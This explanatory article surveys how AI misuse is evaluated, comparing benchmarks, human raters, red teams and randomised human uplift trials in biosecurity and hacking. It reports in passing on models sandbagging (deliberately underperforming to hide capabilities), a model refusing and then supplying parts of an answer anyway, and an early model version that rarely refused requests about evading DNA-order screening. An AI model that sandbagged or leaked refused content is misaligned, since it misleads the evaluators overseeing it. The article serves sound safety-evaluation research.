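# Evaluating AI misuse by testing people and AI together

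## Models, users and what each evaluation measures

An evaluation of AI misuse tests whether an AI system could help someone do deliberate harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. In most evaluations, researchers ask the model questions and grade its answers. In others, they set people the same task, give only some of them the model, and check whether those people get further than the rest. The two approaches can give very different results for the same models.

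Virology is a good example. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Massachusetts, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Three dozen leading experts took portions of it and averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AI model of the time outscored 94% of the expert virologists, even within their own specialities. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, another Massachusetts non-profit, gave 77 laboratory beginners AI models chosen partly for their scores on this test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of them completed the core tasks, which imitate the production of a virus, compared with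 five of the 76 beginners who had only the internet.

The beginners' lack of practical skill explains at most part of their failure in the lab. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), reviewed the participants' transcripts and notebooks and found that the models often gave wrong advice, even on a step that people could do entirely at a computer. High scores on expert-written questions had not guaranteed that the models would advise beginners well or that the beginners would complete the task.

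### Basic terms

Misuse, or malicious use, means using an AI system to cause harm on purpose. This definition follows the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers. It excludes accidents, such as a chatbot malfunctioning and giving a patient bad medical advice.

Safeguards are the measures developers take against misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering questions and answers, and monitoring what users do. Whether they are on during a test affects what it measures. Active Site's trial used models without their safety classifiers, so it measured what the models could teach a person but not what the public products would let through. Participants encountered safeguards in a hacking trial that the research institute RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues report in *Investigating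 the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) that the model refused a query from half of the participants with AI access, and that 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. Safeguards were much less of an obstacle in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive biological information they wanted.

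A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, that researchers give to a model and score the same way each time. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes them as particularly useful to organisations short of time or expertise, but adds that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". In its developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the language model Beam scores 61% on a related test about human pathogens, against 31% for human experts, and all 13 models in the comparison beat the experts. The report nonetheless states that the Virology Capabilities Test measures relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

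Third-party annotation involves people only as raters, who take no part in the conversation but read what the model wrote and judge whether it is harmful, accurate or useful. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, in which Google asked specialists whether its Gemini models had accurately answered 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. They may work at it for a long time and with ingenuity, but their goal is still a piece of text, code or an image, and the exercise usually ends once they have it.

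Uplift is the change AI access makes to what people can accomplish, measured against a baseline of their existing skills and the tools they would otherwise use. In most studies, those tools are the ordinary internet with AI blocked. In the RAND trial, AI access raised the share of novices who finished the easiest of three simulated attacks by an estimated 18 percentage points, and the share of more technical participants by 5. Aguirre and colleagues found most of the trial's estimates statistically insignificant.

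Uplift differs from the older measures because it has a baseline. Suppose a model gives an alarming answer that anyone could have found with a search engine in ten minutes. A rater would mark the output as harmful, and a red team would count a success, yet the model would have added almost nothing to what a malicious person could do. Conversely, patient, innocent-looking help with basic technique might greatly increase what a beginner can do, even if a rater would flag none of the replies.

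Uplift can be zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers with experience of human uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). They call the term "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies, such as a trial with software developers, find that AI access does not improve performance.

### How a randomised trial works

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which participants get the AI. With enough participants, the two groups will be roughly alike in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a clear difference in results is probably due to the AI. If researchers instead compared people who already use AI with people who don't, the users might be younger, keener or better at the task to begin with, and that could explain any difference in results.

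The treatment group has access to AI. The control group works on the same task with only the comparison tools, and its results show what people would have managed without the AI. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, for instance, control participants could search the web but had to avoid the AI summaries that search engines now put above the results.

Chance can still produce a gap between the groups, particularly when few people succeed. By convention, a result is statistically significant when a gap at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time if the AI made no difference. The confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. In about 95 of every 100 trials, a 95% interval will contain the true effect.

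Active Site's result, four successes in the AI group against five in the control group, illustrates both ideas. The P value, which is the probability of the AI group doing at least this well by luck alone, was 0.759, far from statistically significant. The success rate in the AI group was 0.79 times that in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut a beginner's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them, so the result is far from proof that AI makes no difference.

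The randomised trial is the norm for uplift studies. Of the 16 studies that came up in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, 15 were randomised trials with at least one AI group and one control group. They ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and seven of them dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. Zhang and colleagues followed this design only partly. They randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to work on a coding problem with or without AI. Another ten people, from fields like English and philosophy, alternated between the two conditions from one task to the next, so that each served as their own comparison.

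Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding an AI-alone condition, in which the model attempts the same tasks with no participant. Without it, researchers can't tell whether a person and a model achieved a result together or the person merely copied the model's answer.

### Judge, target and operator

Evaluations that "involve humans" may have very little in common, because the people in them do different jobs.

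A judge assesses outputs. The specialists who marked the 50 Gemini answers were judges, and so are the crowdworkers whom companies pay to label replies as harmful or harmless. Vaccaro and colleagues write that most evaluations involving people treat them as "external judges rather than embedded actors". Such evaluations don't measure the judges' own abilities, including anything dangerous they learn while rating.

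A target is the person whom the AI might harm. In a persuasion test, participants talk with a model that argues for some position, and the researchers check whether the participants' beliefs have changed. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (2025), Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues focus mostly on targets, meaning users whom a chatbot manipulates or who come to rely on it too heavily over weeks of conversation. They point out that a rater can identify manipulative language in a reply, but researchers have to study the reader to learn whether it changed the reader's decision. This point applies well beyond persuasion.

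An operator uses the AI to get something done. The beginners in Active Site's laboratory and the participants in RAND's hacking trial were operators. Their score depends on how far they get with the task, such as whether the plan holds together, the cells grow or the program runs. Red-teamers also press a model for help, but their score depends on what the model writes. Operators have to decide what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and, for physical tasks, do the work by hand.

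An operator can also become, in a small way, a target of a model's errors when its confident but wrong answers mislead them. For misuse, though, the operator matters most, because the fear is that someone with bad intentions will use the model. Misuse evaluations therefore need to measure the human-AI system, meaning a person or team together with the AI tools they use.

Some researchers call this evaluation with a "human in the loop", which can be confusing because the phrase usually refers to a safety measure in which a person reviews and approves an automated system's actions before it carries them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also defines it this way. In misuse evaluation, the phrase means only that the evaluation measures the user and the AI together. The user does not approve the AI's actions as a safeguard, and is the source of the danger in the scenario being studied.

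### From a classroom exercise to controlled trials

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes an early test of people using chatbots, run in a class at MIT. Non-scientist students and instructors split into three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate training in the sciences sat out. Each group had an hour, one computer and several chatbots, including GPT-4 with a limit of 25 questions. Their task was to get the chatbots to guide them through planning a pandemic, up to the point of acquiring the agent. Nobody did any laboratory work. The groups reported that the chatbots named four viruses already prominent in the scientific literature, explained in general terms how scientists produce them, directed the students to published methods, and refused only occasionally.

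Soice and colleagues concluded that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify such agents. A one-hour exercise with about ten people is too little evidence for that conclusion. In their methods section, they call the work a "qualitative classroom exercise", without replicate prompts or detailed records, and they accept that chatbots could not yet take a non-expert all the way to causing a pandemic. More seriously, they describe no comparison group that used only a search engine, and the students could search the web on their own devices throughout, so there is no way to tell what the chatbots added. The participants had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics beforehand. The exercise did show that chatbots would readily discuss deliberate pandemics with people who had no training, and Soice and colleagues used it to call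 for outside evaluation of new models before release.

Controlled studies followed in 2024. RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks on paper, OpenAI gave 100 people research questions about biological threats, and Meta gave 62 employee volunteers a cybersecurity challenge. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of earlier work shows no significant effect for any of these studies. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, participants who drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without AI, a significant gain. The 1.7-fold gain with Claude Sonnet 4 was not significant. The table gives no sample size for either result.

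The studies of 2025 and 2026 were mostly larger or longer than earlier ones, and their results differ. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on written and computational biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Active Site studied 153 beginners doing hands-on work for eight weeks and found no significant gain in finished work from using AI. RAND tested 157 participants on hacking between September 2025 and January 2026 and, for the most part, found no significant gain either. Almost none of RAND's participants completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

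RAND's researchers then repeated the same hacking challenges with the AI models of April 2026, running them as agents, which carry out long tasks themselves instead of advising a person how to do them. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The title slightly overstates the result, since the researchers ran the agents themselves and recruited no novices, and no defenders were watching the target systems. But the operator only had to start the program and step in when a process hung.

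## What benchmarks, human raters and red teams leave unmeasured

RAND's agents finished the hacking challenges by themselves, so a test without participants came close to measuring what an attacker could get from them. Most tests of a model's output are further from the harm. They end with an answer on a screen, and somebody would still have to ask for it, understand it and act on it. Anyone who concludes from such a test that a model makes harm easier is relying on an extra premise about that person. The premise depends on the method:

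| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the result supports | What "this model makes harm easier" also requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Fixed questions or tasks | A score | The model can or can't solve problems of this kind | Users could get the same help, put it to use, and not find it elsewhere |
| Human raters | Model outputs and a marking scheme | Labels or grades | The raters consider these outputs harmful, accurate or useful | The raters know what would help an attacker, and an attacker could act on it |
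| Red team | Testers, a model and some time | Harmful outputs, or a failure to get any | People with this much skill and effort can get this output | Real attackers could get it too, and it takes them further than ordinary tools |

Vaccaro and colleagues argue for human trials because of these gaps. They say that benchmarks leave out the interaction between user and model, human raters don't take part in it, and red teams rarely compare the model with ordinary tools. OpenAI has promised to track whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and Anthropic has promised to track whether its models "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both promises require measuring the difference between having the model and not having it, which none of the three methods does.

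### What a benchmark score shows

The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to measuring practical help than most benchmarks. SecureBio wanted to test tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing and struggle to put into writing. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed over 500 problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio discarded any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also left out a little material that it judged too hazardous. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

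A high score shows that a model can give troubleshooting advice that experts would endorse. SecureBio says the test "does not measure hazardousness per se", because researchers use all the methods it covers every day for beneficial work. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warns, based on the same scores, that public AI systems risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors. For that to happen, an amateur would have to get far enough in the lab work to encounter the problem, describe it accurately, tell good advice from bad, and carry out the advice by hand.

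SecureBio anticipates part of this objection. It accepts that asking such detailed questions already takes some expertise, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the AI models themselves can get a beginner as far as the problems that usually require an expert, which are the ones the test covers. This is plausible, but SecureBio had not yet tested it on beginners. Active Site later did, and its beginners completed the core tasks no more often with AI than without. That counts against SecureBio's reply, at least for the models of mid-2025. Even experts don't automatically use a capability that a benchmark has shown. Almost all the virologists SecureBio asked expected large productivity gains from a model that could match them on the test, yet none of them was using a language model at work.

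Other biology benchmarks rest on even more generous assumptions. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI review the tests that eight AI companies reported. They point to one widely used set of questions whose writers put artificial errors into published laboratory protocols and asked models to spot them. Real mistakes may look different, and an attacker could read the correct published version.

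Vaccaro and colleagues raise two more problems. A model might "sandbag", or deliberately underperform in a test, which hides what it can do. Scores on safety benchmarks also tend to rise as models become more capable overall, so a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which critics call "safetywashing". This second problem mostly affects tests of good behaviour, such as truthfulness. It doesn't apply to a virology exam, because those scores should rise with capability. Sandbagging matters more when testing for misuse, because it would make a dangerous model look harmless.

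Benchmarks nonetheless have advantages that will be hard to match with human trials. Ho and Berg call them the only type of evaluation that allows easy numerical comparison over time and between companies. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight benchmarks, ten times each, whereas nobody is going to run 27 laboratory trials. SecureBio now publishes scores for models from nine companies over more than three years, all from one standard procedure, so readers can quickly see whether a new model scores higher than an old one.

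### Ruling out danger with a low score

Ho and Berg write that poor performance on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, whereas good performance is highly ambiguous. Developers could therefore use benchmarks to rule out danger, and Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* has a section of "rule-out evaluations". If giving an attacker serious help requires solving the practical problems that experts solve, and a model does much worse than experts on those problems, then the model probably can't give serious help. For this argument to work, the benchmark has to test something necessary for harm, but it doesn't have to test everything necessary.

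The argument had a weakness even while models scored badly, because a beginner with no expert to consult might gain a good deal from an adviser who is worse than an expert. The expert average was therefore never an obvious safety threshold, but it was convenient, and for a while models stayed below it. Ho and Berg's data show models mostly below the expert baselines in early 2023.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test, but nobody knew this until the results came out in 2025. By then OpenAI's o3, which outscored 94% of the experts, was getting 43.8% on the whole test, about twice their average. After that, nobody could call a leading model low-risk on the grounds that it knew less than a virologist.

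Each answer key records what a few virologists agreed was right, so the result doesn't show that o3 was twice as good at virology. SecureBio's explanation is that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying that consensus, while models had absorbed the views of very many specialists from papers, forums and patents. This fits a later comparison by Hindustan Times, which put model scores of 55% to 61% on a par with teams of top virologists. On this account, a model's advantage comes more from drawing on many specialists' views than from exceptional ability. That may be just as useful to a beginner, but the test doesn't measure whether it is.

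In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It called the step precautionary, saying that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Benchmarks were only part of the evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares developers' risk limits, lists both a virology score of about 35% for the model and a trial in which AI access multiplied participants' scores for written protocols by 1.82. OpenAI and Google also strengthened their precautions that year.

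Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified, though they also concluded that the existing evaluations gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. These views are compatible because a company that has promised to act unless it can rule out a danger should act once its tests can no longer do so, even if they haven't demonstrated the danger.

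### Where the biology benchmarks stand now

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Ho and Berg found that two of the three most common biology benchmarks were largely saturated by June 2025. The third, the Virology Capabilities Test, still leaves room for higher scores. In April 2026 SecureBio measured 52% for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which outscored every expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both on the original test and on an updated version that is harder to answer by shortcuts, compared with 21.6% for experts. The GPT-6.2 Astra scores exclude questions the model refused, so they measure its knowledge rather than what a member of the public could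 get from it.

The test still separates better models from worse ones, but it stopped being able to rule out danger long before it saturated. It is unclear how many of the remaining 39 points models can gain. SecureBio noticed as early as 2025 that models consistently disagreed with the answer key on a few questions, and once models know more than the people who mark them, some of their "errors" may be correct.

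Averages also hide which questions models have learned to answer. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study, tackled this with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use for school and university tests. In a common version of the method, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

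where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When every current model has an ability far above b, P is close to 1 for all of them and the question reveals nothing about which is better. A question is most informative when its difficulty is near the ability of the models taking it.

Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that a set of harder tasks still distinguishes between models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that in theory bear on real-world risk, which is more worrying than a rise in the average would be. However, the relevance of those tasks is a judgement that needs support from evidence of human performance, just as it did for the easier tasks.

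*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds the same unevenness across the steps from an idea to a weapon. Models give people large uplift in forming a plan, and tests of this have saturated. Scores on more technical design work are still climbing. Uplift in carrying out the whole chain of steps is low and uncertain, and it doesn't rise steadily from one model to the next.

Developers have meanwhile moved to a higher threshold. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It still ruled out, "with some uncertainty", that the model could functionally replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. That is much harder to test with questions and answers, because the experts who would have to write the questions are the people the model might replace. In its *Review of the CB risk determination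 in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR said it knew of no automated test for this higher threshold that Anthropic had introduced since May. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe SecureBio's work as also moving beyond whether a model knows biology, towards whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

### Human raters

Raters can assess things that no answer key covers, such as whether a long reply would be useful in practice. Vaccaro and colleagues object that raters are imperfect measuring instruments, because they may lack the right knowledge or be biased. Biosecurity specialists also disagree substantially about how much AI adds to the danger. Google's specialists judged the Gemini answers for accuracy, but an accurate answer may be of no use to a beginner.

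Expert judgement is least reliable when experts judge what a novice could do. For the GPT-5.5 assessment, three SecureBio scientists with 36 years of laboratory experience between them spent about 22 hours questioning the model. They found that it tended to discuss concepts while withholding practical detail, and concluded that this "likely limits uplift for novice actors" but might help experienced ones. They may well be right, but no novices took part, and experienced scientists can easily fill a gap in an explanation without noticing it. A beginner might get stuck on such a gap, or might get further than the experts expect by asking patient follow-up questions.

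The same exercise shows why raters are useful. The scientists saw that the model sometimes refused and then gave parts of the answer anyway. A program that counts refusals would have recorded those replies as safe. Human trials need raters as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) notes that in Anthropic's study of weapons-acquisition plans, the consultancy Deloitte graded the participants' work against a detailed rubric. Deloitte also graded plans from a control group, and comparing the two sets of grades gave a measure of uplift.

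### Red teams

Red-teamers do use the model, often with more skill than any trial participant, so their position is closer to an attacker's. Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-team exercises lack a comparison with ordinary tools and stop at the harmful output, without testing whether anyone could use it. They also object that many exercises are private and produce only a few lines in a company's report.

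OpenAI's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates all three problems. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account of how two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards to look for ideas for new biological threats. They kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge. OpenAI published only their conclusion that the model struggled to come up with creative or novel threats. It withheld the rest because the findings might themselves point people towards something harmful. That is a good reason, but it means that nobody outside can check the conclusion. The experts would also recognise a promising idea that a real beginner would pass over, so the exercise is better evidence about the model than about what a beginner could do with it.

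Anthropic has tried to supply the missing comparison by asking people to estimate it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which expert teams used on demanding research tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they couldn't have done the task in 16 hours without the model. These estimates are better than nothing, and the rise between models is informative if the graders were consistent. But the baseline is an opinion, partly from people who had just spent hours relying on the model. A second set of teams working without it would have provided a measured baseline. The reports were also not very good, with none scoring above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and saving time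 on a plan that wouldn't work gives little uplift.

Red teams are good at finding rare failures. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that does well on standard benchmarks can often still be pushed into forbidden behaviour. One determined specialist getting past a safeguard is enough to show that it has failed. A trial with a hundred beginners could miss the problem, because perhaps none of them would try what the specialist tried. Such a trial also can't set an upper limit on what a skilled user could obtain.

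### Harms that appear only over many turns

Most benchmarks score one reply at a time. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this misses harm that builds up over many replies that each look harmless, as when a chatbot gradually makes a lonely user dependent on it. They say it also misses troubling behaviour that emerges only after several exchanges. They add that standard prompt sets are written as if all users were the same, whereas models adapt their replies to who the user appears to be. Even the rate at which models refuse dangerous requests can vary with the user's apparent identity.

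Only one column of their table of scenarios covers misuse, with planning a biological attack as the example, but the argument partly applies there too. Someone learning a technique over several weeks might receive hundreds of replies that are each unobjectionable, and a test of single replies would miss their combined effect. But longer conversations don't always make a model more helpful. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 15 leading models did about 39% worse on average when they received their instructions over several turns instead of all at once. On that evidence, a single-turn benchmark could just as easily overstate the help a user would get.

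Testing an interaction doesn't always require people. Ibrahim and colleagues count an automated test as interactive if it simulates a user who responds to the model. ImpactBench used 48,540 six-turn conversations between simulated users and ten models. A language model judged the results, and it agreed with the majority of experts 83.3% of the time in the conversations they reviewed. ImpactBench tests for effects on users' wellbeing rather than misuse, but there's no obvious reason why the method couldn't extend to misuse. A simulated novice could ask naive questions and misunderstand the answers, but it couldn't make mistakes in a real experiment. Researchers would also have to check whether its misunderstandings matched those of real novices.

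### Replacing the tests or adding to them

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using human trials alongside existing tests, although the title and opening pages of their position paper might suggest that human trials should take over. They write that benchmarks and red teaming "remain essential", include an AI-alone condition in their trial design, and want to use benchmark scores to decide when a new human trial is necessary. Ibrahim and colleagues also accept that static tests are effective at finding toxic or illegal content. They suggest that once experiments on people have established which model behaviours cause harm, researchers can turn those findings into cheap automated tests. Both papers give reasons not to describe current evaluations as measurements of harm, but neither gives a reason to abandon any of them.

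Speed is another reason to keep output tests. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and tested an early version, with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, on a task about evading the safety screening of DNA orders. The model refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request, and released the model on 17 November. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in a backup layer, which matters if someone gets past the filters. Active Site's participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and a trial of that length begun on 26 October would have ended more than a month after the launch. It might also have missed the fault, because Active Site's participants were doing harmless work and used models with their safety classifiers off.

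*BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of requests that models should refuse or allow, argues that uplift studies are "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained", and therefore can't replace tests that researchers can run on every model. The paper is right that they can't replace these tests, but that doesn't justify running so few uplift studies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial, although OpenAI and Meta had published studies of earlier models.

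Which method is enough depends on the claim. An automated test can establish whether a model refuses a type of request, because that depends only on the model's output and requires no assumptions about users. A red team can test whether a specialist can extract something dangerous. But output tests can't establish that a model helps beginners get further than they otherwise would, however hard the questions are, because that claim is about beginners. OpenAI's newest tests have this limitation. One of them measures how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone, and in the passage that Turner quotes, the company says it has no threshold yet for what "would constitute concerning uplift".

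## Why people using an AI score differently from the AI alone

A user can end up with the wrong answer even when the model gives the right one, and can also catch a model's mistake. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI did far better than novices without it, but on many of the questions the models alone did better still. A benchmark score is therefore a poor estimate of what users will achieve, and a trial with novices is a poor estimate of the most a model could contribute.

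### The steps from a capable model to a result

A person without training who uses a chatbot to solve a technical problem has to ask about the right thing, which is hard when they don't yet know what the problem is, and mention the details that matter. The model then has to answer correctly. The user has to recognise that the answer is correct, combine it with what they have found elsewhere, and act on it properly. A benchmark usually tests only the model's answer, because an expert has already written the question and included the relevant details.

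The losses add up quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows:

| Step | Chance of success if all earlier steps went well |
|---|---|
| User asks the right question | 80% |
| User supplies the necessary context | 80% |
| Model answers correctly | 90% |
| User accepts the correct answer | 80% |
| User combines it correctly with other sources | 90% |
| User acts on it correctly | 90% |

The chance of getting through all six steps is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 37%. A model that was always right would raise this only to 41%. If the model were still right 90% of the time, but its questions helped users enough to raise the success rates of the first two steps to 95% each, the chance would be 53%.

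Retries help a great deal. If the user notices each failure and starts again with the same 37% chance, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.37)ⁿ, which is 61% for two attempts, 75% for three and 90% for five. Correcting errors along the way also helps. If the user or the model repairs half of the failures at every step, an 80% chance of completing a step becomes 90%, a 90% chance becomes 95%, and a single attempt at the whole task succeeds 63% of the time.

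Multiplying the figures in the table is always valid because each one is conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. A researcher who instead measured each step separately, across all users, and multiplied the averages would be assuming that success at one step is independent of success at the next. But people who ask good questions are probably also better at judging answers. The three steps with an 80% chance multiply to 51%. If half of the users never fail at these steps and the other half succeed at each one 60% of the time, the averages are the same, but 61% of users get through all three. The able half always get through, while the others do so only 22% of the time. This difference matters for misuse because the ablest attackers are the most worrying.

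The independence assumption is less accurate for retries. If 37% of people can do the task and the rest never will, five attempts leave the success rate at 37%. Real cases fall between that and the 90% expected if attempts were independent. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), the experiment in which models did worse when instructions arrived piecemeal, gives one reason why retries aren't independent. Models often made assumptions in the early turns, attempted a full solution too soon and then relied on it too heavily, so a second try in the same conversation tends to repeat the first one's mistake. Starting a new conversation avoids this, but it doesn't correct the user's own misconceptions. The user also has to notice the failure, which is easy when a program crashes, but a flaw in a plan for laboratory work may stay hidden for weeks.

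Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, put the early steps into a formula. They write the chance of a response R, given the conversation so far C, as

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

where the sum runs over the intentions I that the user might have. The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a clear request, which a benchmark measures. The second is the chance of inferring that request from what the user wrote. Liu and colleagues argue that the second factor causes most of the loss and that bigger models won't fix it, because information the user left out is simply missing from the conversation. Their remedy is a second model that rewrites the user's messages as a complete instruction, and it reduced the loss in tests with simulated users. A more obvious remedy is for the model to ask. Liu and colleagues are doubtful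 about this because people usually expect an immediate answer, but a large medical trial, described below, suggests that asking works.

### The same questions with and without a user

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared two models alone, people alone, and people chatting with one of the models on the same 396 benchmark questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The models were GPT-4o, a strong model in 2024, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The researchers recruited 650 online workers for the main study and paid them a small bonus for each correct answer.

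Without users, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama. With users, its lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 when people tried each question themselves before using the AI. On mathematics, people using GPT-4o scored higher than people alone but lower than GPT-4o alone. People using Llama scored no lower than Llama alone. Chang and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. Users lowered scores by leaving out information that the benchmark prompt would have contained, but raised them by catching some of the model's mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes.

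Some of the gap came from the answer format rather than from users. Benchmarks often require a model to reply with a single letter, and scores obtained that way differed from the accuracy of people with AI by 21 percentage points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the models answer freely, as they would in a chat, the average difference fell to 10 points. Even then, which questions a model got right alone only moderately predicted which ones its users got right. The correlation was about 0.45, compared with the roughly 0.9 expected if users made no difference.

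### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, ran a similar comparison on biology questions relevant to misuse. The ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI as they answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 47 participants with technical backgrounds to work either with or without AI, and most of them did a single long coding task. Every half hour, participants submitted their best guess and rated their confidence in it.

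Those with AI could choose among several models of early and mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through and joined the list, but only 11% of participants used it. The eight task sets differed widely in length and difficulty:

| Task set | Tasks and time limit for each | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 tasks, 1.5 hours | Controls 5.1%, novices with AI 27.7%, experts 22.2% |
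| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 tasks, 1.5 hours | Controls 10.4%, novices with AI 41.3%, experts 31.0%, models alone 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 tasks, 1.5 hours | Novices with AI 25.3%, experts 32.5%, models alone 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical research skills) | 28 tasks, 1.5 hours | Novices with AI 42.2%, models alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 18 tasks, 4 hours | Novices with AI 27.8%, models alone 10.7%, best model alone 21.1% |
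| World Class Biology (multi-part research questions) | 20 tasks, 6 hours | Novices with AI ahead of controls |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (coding) | 3 tasks, 5 hours | Controls 16.7% and novices with AI 77.8% on the task with the widest gap |
| Long-Form Virology (a design problem in six parts) | 1 task, 13 hours | Controls 58.2%, novices with AI 53.4% |

Novices with AI beat the controls on seven of the eight sets. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer in the two groups, so reading it as "four times as accurate" overstates the difference. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% for the controls and just over 17% for novices with AI, who were more than three times as accurate but still got most answers wrong.

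The novices also beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert baseline. The comparison favoured the novices, because they had up to an hour and a half per question on most sets, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The experts could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. With equal time, the experts might well have closed some of the gap, particularly on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the gap was under six points.

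The comparison with the models alone is more surprising. In their position paper, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a measure of whether a person and an AI achieve more together than the better of the two does alone, which they call synergy:

S = score with AI ÷ the higher of the two solo scores

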